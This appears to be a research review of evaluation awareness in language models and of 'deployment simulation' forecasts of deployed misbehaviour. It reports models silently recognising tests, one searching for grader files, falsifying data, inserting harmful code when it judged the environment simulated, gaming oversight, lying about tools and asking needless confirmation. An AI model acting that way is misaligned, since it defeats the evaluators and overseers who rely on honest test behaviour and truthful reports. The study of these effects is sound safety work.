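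Researchers can test whether recognising an evaluation changes a model's behaviour by keeping the task the same and varying only the description of the situation. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports such experiments as part of a study of 37 open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters. In one, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B received 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as either real or hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% on the real versions to 10.7% on the hypothetical ones. Compliance barely changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%, because almost all of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers.

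This result covers only one small model. If the model treats tests as hypothetical, its refusal rate in tests would understate how often it refuses in real use, which is the opposite of what people usually fear.

A second experiment used harmful requests from HarmBench, a public safety benchmark, with 35 models and four alternative framings. Out of 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 changed the compliance rate by a statistically significant amount. Some changes were large. One hypothetical framing raised the compliance of Qwen2-7B by 30 points. Average compliance was as follows:

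| Framing of the harmful request | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 18.0% |
| States that a grader will assess the response | 13.2% |
| States that the situation is real | 12.2% |

In the experiment by Nayan and colleagues, mentioning a grader made the models more cautious on average, but describing the situation as real had a slightly larger effect. These averages don't support their conclusion that benchmark scores tend to overstate how safe a model is in deployment. The experiment does show that wording can change a safety score substantially for some models. The number of significant effects also depended heavily on the scoring method, with only one under a simple keyword search and 21 under a language-model judge.

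The study also suggests that many smaller models recognise the format of a benchmark rather than its purpose. It measures detection by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment one, where 0.5 is chance. The best model scored 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people. On prompts designed so that format did not reveal the answer, the best score was 0.622, and several good detectors dropped to about chance. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, improved detection more than size did.

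### What the model does not mention

If models always mentioned a test when they noticed one, developers could search the chain of thought for those mentions. In August 2026, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau checked whether models do this in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, using six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They first wrote 16 pairs of short prompts, one telling the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the average difference between a model's internal activity on the two kinds of prompt as a probe direction.

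The probe separated real user conversations from prompts in an honesty benchmark in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Yet a judge found no sign of test awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's outputs on that benchmark. The probe's score, which measures how test-like a prompt looks in the model's internal representations, gave almost no information about whether the model would mention a test. Across models and layers, its correlation with the judge's score for the output stayed below 0.19, and the mutual information between the two scores was less than 0.04 nats, about what a random direction would give.

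Heidari and colleagues also pushed four models' internal activity towards the "evaluator" side during generation, which raised the judge's average score by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a 0-to-3 scale. The direction can therefore influence what a model says about being tested. The experiment did not measure whether it also makes the model behave more safely, which matters more for the safety evaluation score. The probe may also respond to differences in subject matter between the benchmark and ordinary conversations.

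Anthropic has found signs of unspoken test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings, an analysis of the model's internal activity found it privately considering whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests. The model also mentioned testing about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic attributes this increase mainly to more refusals and different phrasing, so more frequent mentions do not necessarily mean that a model recognises more tests.

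These results limit what a developer can conclude when a model doesn't mention being tested. In November 2026, Reflection compared how often Beam mentioned being tested in Reflection's safety evaluations and on prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. The rates were similar except on jailbreaks, where Beam sometimes pointed out that the user was attempting one, a habit Reflection considers potentially useful. The comparison suggests that most of the evaluations aren't obviously artificial, but Reflection warns that a model may be aware of a test without saying so. The WildChat conversations also date from 2023 and 2024, so they imperfectly represent the traffic Beam will receive.

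In another experiment from the same report, Beam was given a DNA design task and searched its working environment for files whose names suggested graders, rubrics or expected answers. It found nothing that helped. Beam rarely commented on testing in ordinary safety conversations, and that low rate would not have predicted this search.

### Awareness in recent system cards

OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that the same test can become easier to recognise as models improve. In the simulation built from internal coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of sessions, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks. In the original sessions, which came from several models, the rate was 0.76%. Some of the increase could reflect a greater tendency to mention tests.

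To check whether awareness of being tested could explain why Astra behaved better than Sol, OpenAI removed every task on which either model showed signs of it. Astra still received about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. This is reasonable evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on awareness the models express. It can't rule out an effect of silent awareness, and OpenAI also reports that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol. Reflection similarly discards automated audits in which a judge thinks Beam recognised the test, but Beam may have recognised it without saying so in the audits that remain.

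The outside evaluator Apollo Research was more cautious. At a high reasoning setting, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol, a difference that sampling error can't explain. Even so, Apollo believes the low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra showed high awareness of being evaluated and Apollo had little time for testing.

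OpenAI uses the term "oversight gaming" for cases where a model acts on its reasoning about grading or monitoring in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. A second model looks for this in the chain of thought. OpenAI acknowledges that this judgement can't establish cause because it relies on interpreting the chain of thought. Meta's finding that test recognition affected behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations suggests the effect is real but far from universal.

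The problem probably grew with the next release. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the overview of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). The two models performed similarly on most alignment evaluations. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores indicate worse alignment in the newer model, because he expects evaluations to become more misleading over time. That is plausible, but measuring how much the newer model's scores depend on evaluation awareness would require an experiment that varies that awareness.

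Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse in a test than it would in deployment. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulated environment that appeared to have internet access by accident. Astra took malicious actions outside the challenge, such as trying to insert harmful code into other people's software, in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only when it correctly believes that nothing is real, the 60 runs overstate the danger in deployment.

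A model can also mistake a real environment for a simulated one. The institute notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted outside their instructions. GPT-5.2's detector made the same kind of mistake on about one in 19 production conversations. A model that is careless whenever it believes it is being tested could therefore cause real harm in some of those conversations.

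## How well have pre-release scores predicted deployed behaviour?

A developer can check how well a test predicts deployed behaviour by recording a forecast, releasing the model and repeating the measurement on real traffic. Williams and colleagues did this with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four OpenAI models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They call their method deployment simulation.

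### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from the previous model's traffic. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the live product.
3. Search the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and write a grader for each one.
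4. Freeze the graders and calculate the share of replies that each one flags. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, run the same graders on the new model's real traffic.

The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment. The other nine mostly concerned misaligned behaviour, such as lying about what a tool returned. The study used GPT-5 only for starting conversations, so it had three releases to forecast. With 20 categories per release, that gave 60 pairs of forecast and outcome.

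The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The main results use the second set, which nobody could have fitted to the outcomes but which came too late to inform the release decision.

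The study compares the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One assumes that every rate stays the same as under the previous model. The other uses OpenAI's hard Challenging Prompts, which cover only nine of the disallowed-content categories. To convert scores on these prompts into forecasts, the researchers used data from only three earlier models to fit a line for each category, relating the logarithm of the hard-prompt failure rate to the logarithm of the production rate.

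### Direction of change

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. In the nine categories that both methods cover, the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and the hard prompts in seven (54%). Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the hard prompts in 16.

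Extremism accounts for much of the difference. None of the four models failed any of the hard extremism prompts, so that test predicted no change three times and was wrong each time. These errors do count against the hard prompts, because a test that every model passes can't show a change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in nine cases out of ten and the hard prompts in seven, and the two cases that separate them both concern violent wrongdoing. The simulation's advantage is therefore less broad than the percentages suggest.

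### Forecast rates

Forecasting the actual rate is harder. Across the 60 pairs, forecast and production rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 per 100,000.

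These figures are less impressive than they sound, because the correlation mainly reflects the simulation's ability to tell common misbehaviour from rare misbehaviour, and what was common in one model is usually common in the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for simply assuming that rates stayed the same. The median error is about 1.5 for both.

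The formal test scored each forecast by the probability it assigned to the observed number of failures. The simulation beat the no-change assumption in 11 of the 20 categories but was slightly worse on average, so the test gave no evidence of an overall gain (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis showed a slight average advantage for the simulation, but it used a rate of 74 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2's fabricated facts instead of the correct 267.7.

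The simulation did better than the hard prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). However, the researchers corrected an error in the hard-prompt forecasts after seeing the outcomes, and they don't treat this result as confirmatory. The March 6 forecasts, the only ones made before release, were not significantly better than either alternative (p = 0.64 and 0.13).

The simulation did best where rates changed most. It beat the no-change assumption in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This comparison favours the simulation, because the first group is exactly the categories where assuming no change is badly wrong. A developer also can't identify those categories in advance. Still, these are the changes a developer most needs to know about, and assuming no change can never predict them. For example, GPT-5.4 lied about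 tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation forecast the new rate to within 5%.

### Sampling error and observed error

How much of the error is just chance? Suppose the simulated and real conversations had the same underlying failure rate, with a and b failures expected in the two samples. The ratio between the two observed rates would then stay, about 95% of the time, within a factor of

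e^(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b))

The table compares this factor with the actual errors for seven of the GPT-5.4 forecasts. Rates are per 100,000 replies. The last column assumes about 200,000 simulated replies (the number of GPT-5.2 conversations in the study) and 700,000 real ones.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 actual | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 actual | Error (factor) | 95% limit from sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
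| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 1.12 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Graphic violence | 11.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 | 1.19 | 1.54 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.74 | 1.23 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.10 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 1.35 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 1.35 |

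The first three errors are small enough to be chance, but the other four aren't. At its real rate, calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, should have appeared about 70 times in the simulation, but it appeared about three times.

By the same calculation, nine of the 20 forecasts missed by more than sampling error would normally allow, compared with about one expected by chance. More simulated conversations would not have fixed these forecasts, because they would only have made the estimate of the wrong number more precise.

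The GPT-5.4 forecasts also tended to make the model look safer than it was. Nine were off by more than a factor of 1.5, and all nine were too low, including those for harassment, hate, extremism, emotional reliance and sexual content involving minors.

### Prompts and environment

A forecast can fail because people send the new model different conversations, or because the simulated setting differs from the live product. Williams and colleagues separated these by running a third measurement after release. Write r(5.4→5.2) for GPT-5.4's simulated failure rate on conversations from GPT-5.2's traffic, r(5.4→5.4) for its simulated rate on conversations from its own traffic, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then

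r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket changes only the conversations, so it measures the error from the prompts. The second uses the same kind of conversations and changes only the setting, so it measures the error from the environment. These errors can offset each other. If old conversations doubled the failure rate and the simulated setting halved it, the forecast would be right by accident.

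The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers mainly suspect that the cause was generating replies through different software from the live product, a problem they say they have since fixed. It makes sense that the prompts mattered less, since both models served the same product only months apart and people probably asked them for similar things. But calculator hacking can occur only when the model uses the browser tool, so a small difference in the tool's setup could remove most opportunities for it.

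This is fairly good news for forecasting, since a developer can improve its own software but can't control what users will ask. A developer can also check for environment error before release by simulating the old model and comparing the result with that model's known production rate. But the bias isn't stable enough to remove with a simple multiplier. For harassment, the simulated rate for GPT-5.2 was 37.6 per 100,000 and the real rate was 56.0. Scaling up GPT-5.4's forecast by the same ratio would have raised it from 36.5 to 54, much closer to the actual rate of 63.4. For non-violent wrongdoing, the same method would have lowered the forecast from 12.0 to 8.0, further from the actual rate of 11.4.

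The researchers suggest drawing prompts from the most recent traffic. They had sampled from a longer period, hoping to average out seasonal habits, but the rates drifted so much during each model's deployment that newer conversations might have been a better guide.

### New kinds of misbehaviour

Graders can only count misbehaviour that somebody has thought to define. The method's third step, a search for untracked problems, is meant to find the rest. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers' automated audit found it when they later ran the audit on a simulation of that release. The audit would therefore have caught the problem in this one model, but the forecast for GPT-5.4 badly underestimated how common calculator hacking was.

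An audit of real conversations after GPT-5.4's release found no new kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers had calculated in advance what such a result would rule out. In 700,000 conversations, a behaviour with a rate of 2.86 per 100,000 appears 20 times on average and has about a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there are at most ten new kinds of misbehaviour at or above that rate, the chance that any of them appears fewer than ten times is at most 5%. A clean audit therefore rules out new misbehaviour at or above that rate with 95% confidence, provided that the audit always detects a behaviour that appears at least ten times.

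This statement is the closest the study comes to a certificate, but it depends on that last condition. The only evidence for that condition is one success with a fairly common behaviour. The statement is also about conversations that had already taken place, so it is a check on the release rather than a forecast.

### Simulating tools

Coding agents are harder to simulate because one session can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and outside services. To test whether simulation is still possible, Williams and colleagues used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees and simulated the tools with a language model.

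The most realistic simulation fooled a judge model about half the time. Its sources included a record of the original session, so it can return the recorded result when the new model issues a command that also appears in the record. The record also lets the simulation reproduce real failures, such as a brief service outage, but is less useful if the new model approaches the task differently. Each source the researchers tested made the simulation more convincing on its own.

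For a simulation, reproducing the real failure rate matters more than fooling a judge, and the results on this are encouraging. OpenAI reports that simulating GPT-5.4 on the model's own coding sessions gave misbehaviour rates that agreed with the real ones "just about, within error bars". The simulation also predicted that GPT-5.5 would be more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories.

*GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes a simulation that suggested GPT-5.6 Sol would take serious unwanted actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI then monitored the model's use inside the company and found increases of similar magnitude. This supports the method, but some of the simulation's starting conversations came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast wasn't based purely on old traffic.

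### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't see a company's private traffic. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which people had shared in exchange for free access to older ChatGPT models. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly ranked pairs of GPT-5-series models by production rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

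That is better than one might expect from conversations two to three years old. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models and 19 categories. WildChat reproduced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to its production rate, although the models in the original conversations never behaved that way. But the correlation between forecast and production rates was only 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of 11 of the production rate.

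The errors were largest where WildChat least resembles current use. In the six categories that relate mainly to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work, they were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages and 3% contain only a greeting, so an evaluator would learn very little from them about a coding agent.

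Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error grew most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled, because it is hard to tell that a model is hiding its doubts without reading its chain of thought.

Sheahan and Carroll also compared 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, using GPT-5.4 to flag anything it judged misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that the WildChat results might reflect a general tendency towards safe behaviour, or that ordinary faults such as made-up facts might drive both rankings. They also worry that an OpenAI judge could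 favour OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. There were no production rates for the other companies' models, so the ranking has not been tested as a forecast of deployed behaviour.

### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has kept using the method, though it has not always been able to check the results. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) called the pipeline "still experimental" and warned of "sometimes significant biases". The card forecast that about 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break the harassment policy, not counting any other safety measures in the product.

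Three months later, OpenAI said it could not fairly compare those forecasts with production because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. Its new forecast for harassment by GPT-5.6 Sol was 8.6 per 100,000. When OpenAI simulated both models with the new pipeline, it found no significant difference in harassment between them. The sixfold drop between the two documents therefore probably reflects changes in how OpenAI measured harassment rather than better behaviour.

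Simulating both models the same way avoids this problem and cancels some of the environment error. With this method, OpenAI forecast a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of about 40% in harmful replies about mental health. It counted a change as significant at p < 0.1 and did not correct for testing many categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories would appear to have changed.

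The simulation environment seems to have improved. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 on its own traffic, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were consistent with chance, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large to be chance. These figures exclude error from changes in what users ask, so a real forecast could have larger errors.

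For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI again simulated internal coding work. Serious flags fell, and minor flags fell from 19.5% of tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol to 13.6% with Astra, though Astra received more flags for searching for passwords and other credentials. OpenAI describes these results as evidence about use inside the company, where the work differs from that of outside customers.

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the comparison with production traffic, because that traffic is private. WildChat consists of conversations with ChatGPT, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than others. Williams and colleagues therefore encourage other companies to measure how well public conversations predict the safety of their own models.

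### An estimate without a bound

Deployment simulation replaces P_eval with an approximation to P_deploy. If the simulated replies are independent, an ordinary split-sample bound limits the failure rate in the simulation. The method does not limit the difference between that rate and the real one, though measurements after release show how large the difference was for that release.

A track record could in principle supply its own bound on forecast error. If releases were interchangeable, the next one would have a 75% chance of a worst error no larger than the worst among the first three. But that worst error is at least 21-fold, and 75% is low confidence for a safety claim. The 60 pairs of forecast and outcome don't help much, because all the forecasts for one release share the same conversations and software, so one fault can distort many of them. Releases also aren't really interchangeable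 when the developer keeps changing the simulation, because changes that improve the next forecast make the old track record less relevant to it.

The forecast and the check after release both left out file attachments, business accounts, temporary chats, and everyone who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. The two could therefore agree perfectly even if the model misbehaved in every excluded conversation. People who choose a temporary chat may well ask about more sensitive things than average.

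OpenAI says the method also can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and continues to rely on red-teaming and targeted tests for such risks. If a simulation of 200,000 replies contains no failures of some kind, the 95% upper limit on their rate is 1.5 per 100,000, even if the simulation is perfect. Oversampling risky conversations could help with known dangers.

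New abilities are a harder problem, because old conversations may give the model no chance to use them. Someone chatting with a model that could not control a computer would not have asked it to move money between accounts. The four models in the study were similar products released within about seven months, and Williams and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden jump in what a model can do.
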